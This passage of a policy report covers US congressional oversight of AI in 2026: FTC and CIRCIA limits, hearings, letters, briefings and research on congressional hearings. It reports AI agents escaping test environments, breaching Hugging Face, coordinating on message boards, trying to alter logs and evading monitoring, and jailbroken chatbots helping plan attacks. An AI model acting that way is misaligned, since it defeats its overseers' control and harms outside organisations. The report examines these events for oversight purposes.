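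Even a successful case would have limited effects. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. The order must also be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order that told LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain reasonable security, because the wording was too vague to enforce. The FTC would have to spell out how an AI laboratory should contain thousands of agents, and even specialists have few settled answers about how to do that.

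Section 5 does not let the FTC license models or require every developer to test them. The words "is likely to" allow the agency to act before anyone is harmed, but Ferguson has been sceptical of doing so with AI.

Confidence in existing law extends beyond Republicans. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued in September that prosecutors needed no new laws to pursue the heads of AI companies, according to Wright's *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (2026). Three weeks later she called on Congress to help regulate AI and described self-regulation by big technology companies as "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Prosecutors can use existing laws while Congress writes better ones, so Burlison's question did not require members to choose between the two.

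### A reporting law without a rule

Leiserson had in mind the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Congress passed it in 2022 after attacks such as the one on Colonial Pipeline, which interrupted fuel supplies along the East Coast. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to tell CISA about substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). These duties begin only when a final rule takes effect that defines who must report and which incidents count, and no such rule was in force more than four years after the law passed.

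CISA published a proposal in 2024, and industry objected to its breadth. The Edison Electric Institute (EEI, 2025), which represents electric companies, told a House subcommittee that one member expected to file roughly 65,000 reports through 2033. That is about a third of the more than 200,000 reports CISA expected from everyone, though EEI mistakenly said it vastly exceeded CISA's estimate. Still, if a single company really expected to file that many, CISA's estimate was probably far too low. EEI also cited a government count of 45 existing federal requirements to report cyber incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Regulatory Reset?* (2025) gives the hearing's title as "Regulatory Harm or Harmonization?"

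CISA then missed its legal deadline, and a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security disrupted its schedule. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). In *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, the law firm Wiley told clients that the review gave them a last opportunity to comment. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

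On November 10, the rule was still waiting for White House review, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA had meanwhile added more detailed questions about attackers' methods to its existing reporting form.

This history supports Burlison's complaint that regulation is slow, but it also weakens his case for relying on existing laws, because one of the most relevant did not yet require anyone to report anything.

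### Whether it would have covered the agents

A final CIRCIA rule would have required reports on only part of what happened in 2026, because the law puts the duty to report on the organization that suffers an incident. The table assumes that CISA's 2024 proposed rule had been in force. The proposal covered larger organizations in 16 sectors, including information technology, and some smaller ones.

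| Case | Who would have had to report | What the government might have missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | Possibly Hugging Face, depending on its size and services | OpenAI's role, which Hugging Face could not report until it knew |
| Anthropic's models enter three organizations' systems during tests | Each organization, if the rule covered it and the effects were substantial | Anthropic's own account of the tests |
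| An attacker uses AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico | Nobody, because the utility is foreign and the attack failed | The attacker's methods |
| A defensive agent shuts down a city's water by mistake (Ramirez's example) | Probably nobody, because the agent had permission to be there | The whole event |

OpenAI might have had to report as a victim if its agents had seriously damaged its own systems, but it would not have had to report simply because they had damaged someone else's. Plummer's proposal would fill this gap by requiring the developer to report, since the developer is usually the only party that can explain what its agents were trying to do.

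CIRCIA does contain a useful model for such a duty, because it largely bars people from using the reports as evidence in court. A similar protection for AI developers would reduce the risk that companies facing large damages investigate less or stay quiet. Victims could still sue, but they would have to prove their case from other evidence.

In October, Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, had told the whole industry to report incidents immediately and fix them, according to Curi. The task force was responding to what the administration called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. The announcement is aimed at the right companies, but a presidential task force cannot penalize a company for failing to report unless a statute gives the government that power.

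Another existing law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was due to expire on December 11, nine days after the hearing. Shri Thanedar had wanted to extend this threat-sharing law a year earlier, and a stopgap measure was keeping it in force. Banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

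### The Science Committee's hearing on benefits

A day earlier, on December 1, a House Science subcommittee under Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had held its own hearing on AI. The House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026) gives the subject as how AI "is improving American lives and advancing discovery". That hearing was therefore framed around how AI produces benefits, which were taken as given, whereas the Oversight subcommittees began with the damage.

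The two hearings shared no witnesses. The Science panel heard from Gevorg Grigoryan, a co-founder of the drug company Generate:Biomedicines; Donald Overton Jr., who runs A11yVets; Olivia Gámez Holzhaus, founder of Rhodium Scientific; and the mathematician Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles. It had no witness from a security company or an AI safety group.

The difference partly reflects jurisdiction, since the Science Committee covers research and the Oversight Committee covers nearly everything the government does. Still, it left members of each panel with only part of the evidence they needed. Burlison wanted the United States to lead the world in AI and told Congress to be careful about regulating it. Grigoryan, who had testified to another committee the day before, could have told him whether a few weeks of extra testing on a frontier model would delay a new drug.

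### Plans for January 2027

One more House hearing was scheduled before the new Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* announces a December 10 session on frontier AI, encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident. The witness list includes Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, whose colleague Kurt Gaudette had described the Monterrey attack to senators in September, but again no developer of frontier models.

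House Democrats have promised investigations into how AI companies secure their tests. In the Senate, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat and the incoming chair of the Homeland Security Committee, is preparing hearings on the use of chatbots to plan terrorist attacks. Government investigators had asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with an attack in the United States, and all four produced proposals, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*.

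The result embarrasses four companies that say their chatbots refuse such requests. To judge the danger, senators would also need to know how many attempts each proposal took, whether the plans were workable, and whether they contained anything a web search would not have found. Those details could be dangerous to publish, so the committee may have to discuss some of them in private.

Hassan's subject is also harder for the FTC to address than the July breach. A terrorist who uses a chatbot is a third party misusing a general-purpose tool, and Ferguson thought the agency should leave the developer alone in that situation. The FTC could still act if a company had misled customers about its safeguards, but it could not easily punish the company for the chatbot's dangerous answer. Hassan will be better placed than Josh Hawley was in September to question the people who built the chatbots. Altman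 declined Hawley's invitation, but under current rules Hassan could normally subpoena him.

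## Questions asked outside public hearings: letters, briefings and interviews

In 2026, members of Congress also questioned AI companies outside hearings by writing letters, asking for briefings and holding a round table. A company can refuse these requests unless a committee issues a subpoena, so members mostly learned what the companies were willing to tell them.

### The April round table

On April 16, a House Oversight subcommittee invited AI executives, academics and companies that use AI to a round-table discussion rather than formal testimony. Press coverage made many of the members' questions public. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026), Virginia Democrat James Walkinshaw was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive government data to chatbots. South Carolina Republican William Timmons asked whether using someone's likeness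 in AI-made pornography should be illegal. Eric Burlison asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us". But he also wanted the government to fund safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models work, which makes his reassurance less convincing. The session covered so many subjects that members had little chance to pursue any of them.

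### Classified briefings

OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. A committee aide said the briefings covered the companies' newest models for cybersecurity, the danger to critical infrastructure, and Chinese distillation of AI models. What the companies said on these subjects is not public. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House.

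At another briefing the same week, committee members saw how people could use jailbroken models (models with their safeguards bypassed) to carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and said that AI needed guardrails. Andy Ogles said Congress was "light years behind". Less than two months later, he chaired the June hearing on frontier models, though Mythos was already a good reason to hold one.

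### The August letters

On August 10, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led letters to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI, and 22 of them also signed the one to Anthropic, for a total of 51 signatures (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

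Both letters asked the companies to publish their logs and to answer by August 24. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published the letter to OpenAI, which has 23 numbered questions, many with several parts. The table groups the questions by subject. The answers come from a follow-up letter by Casar (2026) and from The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

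| Questions to OpenAI, with their numbers in the letter | What OpenAI or outside investigators had made public by early September |
|---|---|
| When did the agents start the test, escape and reach Hugging Face, and when did OpenAI notice, stop them and contact Hugging Face? (1) | A timeline from the agents' first message in May to OpenAI's discovery of the breach in July |
| Which models took part, what safety training and tools did they have, does OpenAI use them for other work, and are its next models related? (2, 3, 14, 20) | The main one was an internal research model, about as capable as a model OpenAI had released |
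| How often had models escaped or broken into other systems, and has OpenAI found every case? (4, 13, 17, 18) | OpenAI mentioned earlier activities in May and June but did not count them |
| Had anyone warned OpenAI, when did it learn that models could escape, and when could it have stopped them? (5, 6, 9, 10) | Staff saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May but did not understand the implications |
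| Did OpenAI monitor the agents, had anyone or anything disconnected the monitoring in earlier tests, and did agents leave notes to help later ones escape? (8, 15) | Investigators found agents trying to alter logs; OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the disconnections |
| How had OpenAI classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, its own safety policy, and did it apply the required safeguards? (11, 22) | OpenAI did not give the classification |
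| Why did the agents attack, and what were their instructions and scoring rules? (12) | Two reports described the instructions but did not publish them |
| How many unknown vulnerabilities did the models find, and had OpenAI reported them? (16) | OpenAI pointed to technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog |
| What would OpenAI change, had it paused all training, and would it keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had safeguards to prevent a repeat? (7, 19) | It paused one kind of training on frontier models and promised more monitoring, but gave no guarantee and did not address self-improving AI |
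| Whom must OpenAI tell about such incidents, and had it told law enforcement? (21) | It named no agency |
| What did OpenAI still not know? (23) | METR listed as an open question whether the breach was part of a broader pattern |

OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late, and mostly referred Casar to material it or others had already published. It did not release the logs. On September 2 Casar called the reply "insufficient", listed nine points that OpenAI had not answered and set a new deadline of September 15. The letters were only partly responsible for what became public, because OpenAI had given a technical talk on the breach four days before Casar wrote, but they did give the public a precise list of what the company had left out.

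The letter to Anthropic, which the Office of Rep. Casar also published, has 17 questions. Most repeat those to OpenAI, on timing, monitoring, the models' objectives, earlier incidents, vulnerabilities and who must hear about them. Others were specific to Anthropic:

- Had Anthropic checked the test environment run by Irregular, its outside evaluator, and why did Irregular not notice the break-ins?
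- How had Claude "tried and failed" to get real money?
- How did Anthropic know that its models really believed their internet access was simulated?

The letter's last question was about Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. The company had blamed faulty test arrangements rather than the models' goals, apparently because the models had written that they thought the internet access was simulated. The letter pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found such written reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. It asked whether the company had examined the models' internal activity or rerun the tests under different conditions. An executive could hardly have answered that properly in the five minutes a member gets at a hearing.

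Anthropic also replied, but according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), it did not release its logs or fully answer most of the questions, including how often its models had left their permitted environment in the past year. Casar was about to sponsor a bill to pause advanced AI development, so he was not a neutral judge of the replies, though anyone can check whether a company has published its logs.

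### Why Democrats could not force a hearing

Also on August 10, a group of 19 Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange open hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026)). They had to ask because Republicans held the majority and chaired every House committee. Democrats had the right to call witnesses only after a chair had scheduled a hearing. A majority of a committee's members can call a meeting against the chair's wishes, but Democrats would have needed Republican votes to do that or to subpoena Sam Altman without the chair.

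In a letter dated July 31, Ogles and Delia Ramirez asked Altman for a briefing on how OpenAI secured and monitored its tests (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Ogles, a Republican chair, could have scheduled a hearing instead. The two members also wrote that safeguards on AI models can stop defenders from using those models to investigate an attack, a problem missing from Casar's letters. Ramirez then signed Casar's letters and the request to Johnson.

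### The September letters from senators

Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman on September 9. Researchers had just found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The letter, which the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published, asked seven questions, with answers due on September 24:

1. What are all the incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped and did something unauthorized?
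2. Which websites and other channels did the agents use to coordinate, and how did OpenAI miss nearly 20,000 posts?
3. Did OpenAI restrict what the investigators from METR and Redwood Research could see?
4. What has OpenAI done to find out whether technical changes in its new model, GPT-6 Astra, make oversight harder?
5. Why did it release Astra knowing that the model was better at evading monitoring?
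6. When did it learn that agents might have used other sites, and why did it not disclose this?
7. When did the board's safety committee hear about the breaches, and which of its recommendations has the company not followed?

The third question needed a clear answer because accounts of the period covered by the data differed. Blumenthal, citing *The New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had given the investigators data on a single week. Casar said the data covered June 26 to July 13, more than two weeks. Neither period includes May, when agents first used the message boards.

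Josh Hawley opened a formal investigation the next day. He gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions and supply a wide range of documents, Axios reported. He wanted internal communications, technical information and the reasons for OpenAI's decisions, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. He also asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Separately, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models.

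In response, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The statement did not provide the internal communications Hawley wanted or the access Van Hollen had requested.

Hawley's letter was no more binding than Casar's, but as a subcommittee chair he could follow it with a hearing. He held one on September 30, a day before his deadline for answers, so senators could not rely on having the answers by then.

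### Sanders's private briefing

Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, arranged a private one-hour briefing for senators of both parties on September 16. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI and now one of its best-known critics; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which urges more caution; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. No AI company was due to speak.

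At the briefing, Cotra could tell senators what the investigators had found, and the senators could ask follow-up questions without cameras. But the public got no transcript to check. The briefing can't have prompted Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, because he had announced it the week before. The briefing was more likely to help him win support for the bill.

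### Altman stays away

Hawley invited Altman to the September 30 hearing and said Altman had declined, Liu reported. But soon after the breach, Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were both due to meet privately with Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner's spokesperson would not disclose the agenda, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*.

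Altman's absence mattered because OpenAI had already disclosed much of what happened. The Next Web argued that the useful remaining questions were why the tests restarted on July 8, who authorized the restart, and whom staff had told about the warning sign in late May. Chris Painter of METR could tell senators what the agents had done, but he had not made those decisions.

Forcing Altman to appear would have required a subpoena, and punishing him for ignoring it would probably have required a vote of the full Senate. Hawley might not have won that vote, because his call for new AI regulation was, according to Roll Call, at odds with much of his party and the White House.

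### Proposals for a fuller investigation

The day before the hearing, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, published a brief titled *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), which argued that the government should evaluate systemic failures in order to establish meaningful regulation. The summer's incidents support looking beyond a single company. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all used Irregular for security testing, and that Irregular's test environments had stayed connected to the internet. A letter to one company is unlikely to uncover a weakness that several companies share.

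Other proposals were about who should investigate. In *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), Public Citizen asked Congress to investigate immediately. Common Dreams reported a proposal by Arnold and Llerena for an expert federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The new body could compel documents and testimony, but only after a clear trigger and only about that incident, and the law could protect some confidential information. Companies would have to preserve evidence, as airlines must preserve wreckage.

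Lieu (2025), a Democratic representative from California, had earlier proposed turning the House's AI task force into a select committee with its own staff, public hearings and sworn witnesses. The House could create this committee by its own vote. A new federal body modeled on crash investigators would need a law, but it would probably make more progress with the technical evidence because its staff would be specialists who don't have to run for re-election.

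In September, OpenAI asked Congress for national safety rules, including a requirement to give written notice when a model gets around security controls. Such a rule would make companies report future cases without waiting for a letter, but it might not reveal the past cases that OpenAI had declined to count for Casar.

### Private briefings or sworn public testimony

Private briefings are better than public hearings for sharing information that would be dangerous to publish. Members could watch a jailbroken model help plan a bombing without the method appearing on a webcast. Briefings are also faster to arrange. In April OpenAI briefed several committees within a week. Andrew Garbarino, the Homeland Security chairman, told Axios that such contacts helped ensure "Congress is asking the right questions".

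People may also speak more frankly in private, though the evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI admitted in a public report that its staff had missed a warning in May. At the April round table, which the press covered, Maxwell Frost said he had no "faith in this institution" to adopt sensible safeguards.

A private briefing often presents only one side. In April the companies briefed staff without their critics present, and in September Sanders's speakers were due to brief senators without the companies present. At a hearing, witnesses can contradict each other in front of the members, and outside experts can correct them afterwards.

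Lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime even without an oath, so the oath adds less than it seems to. The public record is more valuable. Anyone can compare Altman's request for licences in 2023 with his opposition to government approval in 2025, because he said both at open hearings. People who did not attend the April briefings cannot compare what was said there in the same way.

A transcribed interview has some of the advantages of both. Committee investigators can question an engineer for hours in private, and the committee can later publish the transcript without the dangerous details. Garbarino and John Moolenaar did something similar in their investigation of Chinese models, which drew on private briefings and ended in a public report. If interviews settled the technical facts first, a public hearing on the Hugging Face breach could concentrate on OpenAI's decisions,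 including the one to let the tests restart. Naming the person who made that decision might embarrass the company but would give hackers little help.

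## What research finds about witnesses, questions and influence

Political scientists have studied congressional hearings on many subjects, and their findings help show what is unusual about the AI hearings. Nearly all their data predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025) points out that members of Congress are rarely experts on the subjects they legislate on and depend on outsiders for information. Much of the research therefore concerns the choice of witnesses.

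### Who testifies

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) covers 755,540 witnesses who testified at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018, and sorts them by employer into 18 types. The table compares these witnesses, for some of the types, with the 23 who testified at six AI hearings: the House hearings of June, September and December 2025, June 2026 and December 2, 2026, and Josh Hawley's Senate hearing of September 2026.

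| Type of witness | All hearings, 1960 to 2018 | Six AI hearings, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25% | None |
| State and local government | 11% | None |
| Companies (including one investor) | 9% | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| Think tanks and universities | 8% | 4 of 23 (17%) |
| Nonprofits (including AI safety researchers) | 8% | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| Trade associations | 6% | 1 of 23 (4%) |
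| Unions | 2% | None |

The comparison is rough because the historical figures include budget reviews and confirmations, where officials naturally dominate, and because some of the nonprofits could count as think tanks. Still, it is striking that no serving officials testified, since several of these hearings concerned what CISA and other agencies should do.

Ban and colleagues also compared House hearings on a specific bill with those held before a committee had settled on one. Committees without a bill invited relatively more officials, researchers and companies. Once they had a bill, they invited more unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose reactions help members judge the bill's political prospects. Most of the AI hearings had no bill, which may partly explain the absence of unions that Leach criticized in the Senate's 2023 to 2024 series, but not the absence of officials.

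Party control has a smaller effect. When the president's opponents controlled the House, the share of officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rose by about two points, from an average of 9.3%. The share of officials fell only on issues the president had emphasized in State of the Union speeches. In 2025 and 2026 Republicans held both the House and the White House, so officials should have made up a larger share of witnesses than usual. From January 2027 Democratic chairs will face a Republican president, and these results suggest they will rely even more on outside experts. Democratic majorities have also invited more unions and fewer trade associations.

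In a companion paper, Ban, Park and You (2022) found that partisan incentives also affect how much information federal officials give Congress and how good it is.

The choice of witnesses matters because different types offer different information. Ban and colleagues counted words associated with analysis rather than anecdote in House transcripts. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of such words and ordinary citizens one of the lowest. The gap was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. The measure is crude because a witness can use analytical words to say something false.

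Their evidence on Congress's own expertise is more directly relevant to AI. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which advised committees on new technologies, until House Republicans eliminated its funding in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on it most, Energy and Commerce and Science, with committees that had used it little. After the office closed, the two committees' share of witnesses from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24%. The likely reason is that the office's staff had helped them find and understand such experts. If the office had only saved them the trouble of finding experts, they should have invited more after it closed. But the closure heavily affected only two committees, and Congress cut committee staff at the same time, so the closure may not account for the whole drop.

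Dye predicts that academics will make up a larger share of expert witnesses when an issue is new, because think tanks and interest groups have not yet produced their own analyses. The AI hearings fit this prediction. Four of the nine witnesses at the Senate's first three hearings in 2023 were academics, compared with only one of the 23 witnesses in the table. But the result depends on which hearings are counted. The table leaves out, for example, the House Science Committee hearing at which the mathematician Terence Tao testified, held the day before the last hearing in the table.

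### When members perform for an audience

Members also use hearings to send political messages, which political scientists call grandstanding. *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (Park, 2021) measured it in more than a million statements from 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. Park defined a grandstanding statement as one that praises or denounces someone, takes a position on a policy, or asks a question meant to embarrass a witness. She contrasted these with statements that give facts or seek information.

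Park hired online workers and trained them to pick which of two paragraphs had more grandstanding. Their 30,000 comparisons gave her scores for 3,000 paragraphs, which she used to train a statistical model that scored all the other statements from 0 to 100. On 300 paragraphs that she held back, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the workers' scores, which is good but leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

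Her main idea is that members perform when they have little power to legislate. To test it, she compared each member's behavior in different circumstances, so that naturally theatrical politicians would not distort the result.

| Circumstance | Increase in the member's score |
|---|---|
| In the minority instead of the majority, under divided government | 0.6 points |
| In the minority instead of the majority, when one party controls the government | 1.3 points |
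| On a powerful committee, such as Ways and Means, instead of another | 2.5 points |
| On a foreign affairs or national security committee instead of another | 2.1 points |

The differences support her idea, but they are small. A typical member's score varied by about 4.3 points from one Congress to the next. Park calls the evidence descriptive, not definitive. She also concludes that majority members grandstand more under divided government, but her estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. It is therefore weak evidence that Democratic chairs will grandstand more from January.

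A statement can score high and still be useful. Seth Magaziner's remark in June 2026 about selling Mythos to Vladimir Putin would probably score high, but it led to his useful question about mandatory vetting. *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, by Eldes, Fong and Lowande, measured confrontation and information separately by asking congressional staff to judge exchanges between members and witnesses. Members of the president's party were less confrontational but revealed no more or less information than other members. The study covers oversight of federal agencies, and company executives may react differently to hostile questions.

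Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in Congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, found more grandstanding at hearings about problems than at those about solutions or how to carry them out. They suggest that media coverage encourages it. A hearing called "Rogue AI" met both conditions, since it was about a problem and was held two months after a widely reported breach.

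Voters appear to reward grandstanding. In *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (2023), Park compared members' grandstanding scores with their election results. When members grandstand more than they did in the previous Congress, "their vote share tends to increase", as she put it in Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021). Few voters watch subcommittee hearings, so members probably gain more from the clips and press releases they make afterwards. The pattern could also arise because members who expect a strong challenger might campaign harder everywhere, with grandstanding only a small part of the effort.

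Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) coded nearly 22,000 hearings from 1971 to 2010 and found that the quality of the information committees gathered declined rapidly on some issues and much less on others.

### Why a committee would hold a hearing at all

Hearings may be useful even though committee members often do not appear persuaded by what they hear. In *Information and Congressional Hearings*, Diermeier and Feddersen (1998) used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to explain why. They argued that even if the committee learns nothing from a hearing, it may still inform the rest of the chamber, which has to vote on the committee's bill.

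In a simple example with invented numbers, a committee wants to pass an AI testing bill whether or not a certain danger is real. The House wants the bill only if the danger is real, and thinks there is a 40% chance that it is. Because that is below 50%, the House will reject the bill unless it learns more.

1. The committee studies the subject and finds out whether the danger is real.
2. It cannot simply tell the House, because it would call the danger real in any case, and the House knows this.
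3. It can hold a hearing, which costs 4 points in staff time and lost opportunities. Passing the bill is worth 10 points to the committee.
4. If the danger is real, the testimony holds up. If it is not, there is a 70% chance that a witness or a member exposes the weakness.
5. The House passes the bill only if the committee holds a hearing and nobody exposes a weakness.

The committee can now work out whether a hearing is worth the cost.

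| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bill passes after a hearing | 100% | 30% |
| Average benefit to the committee | 10 | 3 |
| Cost of the hearing | 4 | 4 |
| Net result | +6 | −1 |

The committee will therefore hold a hearing only if the danger is real. This lets the House infer from the decision to hold a hearing that the danger is real, even though the committee is biased and never changes its mind. The testimony still matters, because the risk of exposure stops the committee from holding a hearing on a weak case.

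The committee also has a reason to study the subject first. It gains an average of 2.4 points per bill if it checks the facts and drops the weak cases, compared with 1.8 if it holds a hearing on every such bill without checking.

This result depends on how many points a hearing takes from the committee. If it took only 2, the committee would gain an average of 1 point by holding a hearing on a weak case, so it would hold hearings on every such bill. Of 100 bills, 40 would pass because the danger was real and 18 because nobody had exposed the weakness. A hearing that takes few points is thus a less reliable signal than one that takes many. By this logic, the House should not have inferred much from the mere fact that Andy Ogles held the thinly attended June 2026 hearing.

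The theory helps explain Hawley's September hearing. He had announced the main elements of his bill the day before, so he hardly needed the witnesses to make up his mind, but they could still inform other senators.

Diermeier and Feddersen's result comes from a model, not from data on real hearings. The model treats the committee as a single actor, although the parties on it often want different things. It is also less useful when party leaders never allow a vote. In *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings*, Park divided the committee into a majority and a minority member with unequal resources, added the political gains from posturing, and tested the predictions with people in a laboratory. Such an experiment can isolate one incentive at a time, but its participants have no donors, voters or party leaders to please.

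### How the parties' questions differ

The C-QUERI dataset, compiled by Rudra and colleagues, covers questions and answers from 16,130 hearings in both chambers over 20 years, with 1,774 committee members and 69,149 witnesses. Official transcripts are long plain-text files that do not mark which passages are questions, so Rudra and colleagues had to extract the exchanges by computer.

The researchers first split each transcript wherever a new speaker's name appeared. Committees format names differently, so the program combined hand-written rules with a language model trained to recognize names. This produced about 3.3 million passages. The researchers checked 5,000 of them and found 94% correct. Most errors were passages that ran two speakers together.

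Next they trained a second model to tell questions from answers. They had no labelled hearings to train it on, so they used about 120,000 posts from Reddit sessions in which users question a guest, along with written questions to British ministers. They report 87% accuracy on 800 hearing passages that people had labelled, but their published breakdown covers only 770 of these passages. The model did much better on answers than on questions, where it got 291 of 379 right. Members often make long speeches with a question at the end, which may be harder to classify than a Reddit post.

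Finally, they removed the speakers' names and trained a model to predict from a question's text whether a Democrat or a Republican had asked it. It was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the party that asked more questions. The parties' questions therefore differ, but not by much. With the names left in, accuracy rose to 92% because the model could recognize the politicians.

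The differences varied by committee, and not in the way one might expect.

| Committee | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the party with more questions |
|---|---|---|
| House and Senate Veterans' Affairs | 61% | 50% |
| House Energy and Commerce | 64% | 55% |
| House and Senate Judiciary | 63% | 55% |
| Senate Homeland Security | 67% | 64% |
| House Oversight | 72% | 70% |
| Senate Commerce | 61% | 61% |

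The model could barely distinguish Democrats from Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, which is famous for partisan fights. Rudra and colleagues suggest that both parties there use the same aggressive style and differ mainly in whom they attack. That is plausible, and it shows a limit of the method, because two members can ask identically worded questions for opposite purposes.

They also found that Republicans used more assertive words and more hedges, while Democrats used more words expressing positive opinions. These differences are averages over two decades and may not hold in a particular hearing. In Rudra and colleagues' results, three general-purpose language models identified the questioner's party from the question alone about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the larger party. This contradicts their statement that such models did no better than guessing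 the larger party.

The dataset's main weakness for AI is that it includes only transcripts available by April 2022, so it has none of the hearings on frontier models. The AI hearings seem consistent with a modest difference between the parties. In June 2025, for example, Republicans and Democrats on the China committee both asked about losing control of AI. Researchers could run the same program on newer transcripts as they appear, but many from 2026 may not be available until 2028.

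### Whether testimony helps a bill pass

Very few researchers have tested whether testimony changes a bill's chances. The sociologist Paul Burstein studied whether organized advocacy of any kind does. In *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014), he reports that the advocacy he had measured through press coverage had "virtually no impact on policy change". He then turned to hearings, where legislators ask for information and can question the people who supply it.

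In a 2007 study, Burstein and Elizabeth Hirsh coded the arguments that witnesses made about a sample of policy proposals in Congress and compared the arguments with what became of the proposals. Supporters tended to stress how serious a problem was, while opponents tried to change the terms of the debate. Information about whether a policy would work was especially strongly associated with its success in Congress.

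If that result applies to AI, many witnesses have been making the less useful argument. Daniel Kokotajlo and others have told Congress a lot about how serious the danger is, but witnesses have offered much less evidence that a particular rule would reduce it. However, the study cannot rule out that the best proposals tend to have the best evidence behind them and would have passed anyway.

Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) examined "Dear Colleague" letters, in which members ask one another to support a bill and often list the groups that endorse it. Early in the legislative process, an endorsement from a well-connected group helped a bill gain cosponsors. Later, such a group had less influence directly, and bills with many endorsements and many cosponsors were the most likely to pass.

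These findings suggest that the timing of an endorsement matters. Jack Cable's support for the PILLAR Act, for example, came too late to attract House cosponsors because the House had already passed the bill. However, the findings are about letters rather than testimony, and groups may prefer to endorse bills that already look likely to succeed.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Testimony can predict whether a bill passes without influencing any member, because chairs can choose witnesses who support the outcome they already want. Suppose one chair has the votes to pass a bill and invites four supporters, while another wants to block a bill and invites four opponents. If both chairs succeed, the testimony will have predicted both results even if no member listened to it. Ogles already wanted an American open-weight strategy before Cable recommended one, so a later bill on the subject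 is poor evidence that Cable persuaded him.

A similar problem arises because a crisis can prompt a hearing and a bill at the same time. Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the day after Hawley's hearing, but both the hearing and the bill followed the breach of Hugging Face, and Hawley had already planned the bill. In a dataset of hearings and bills, the one-day gap would look like very fast influence.

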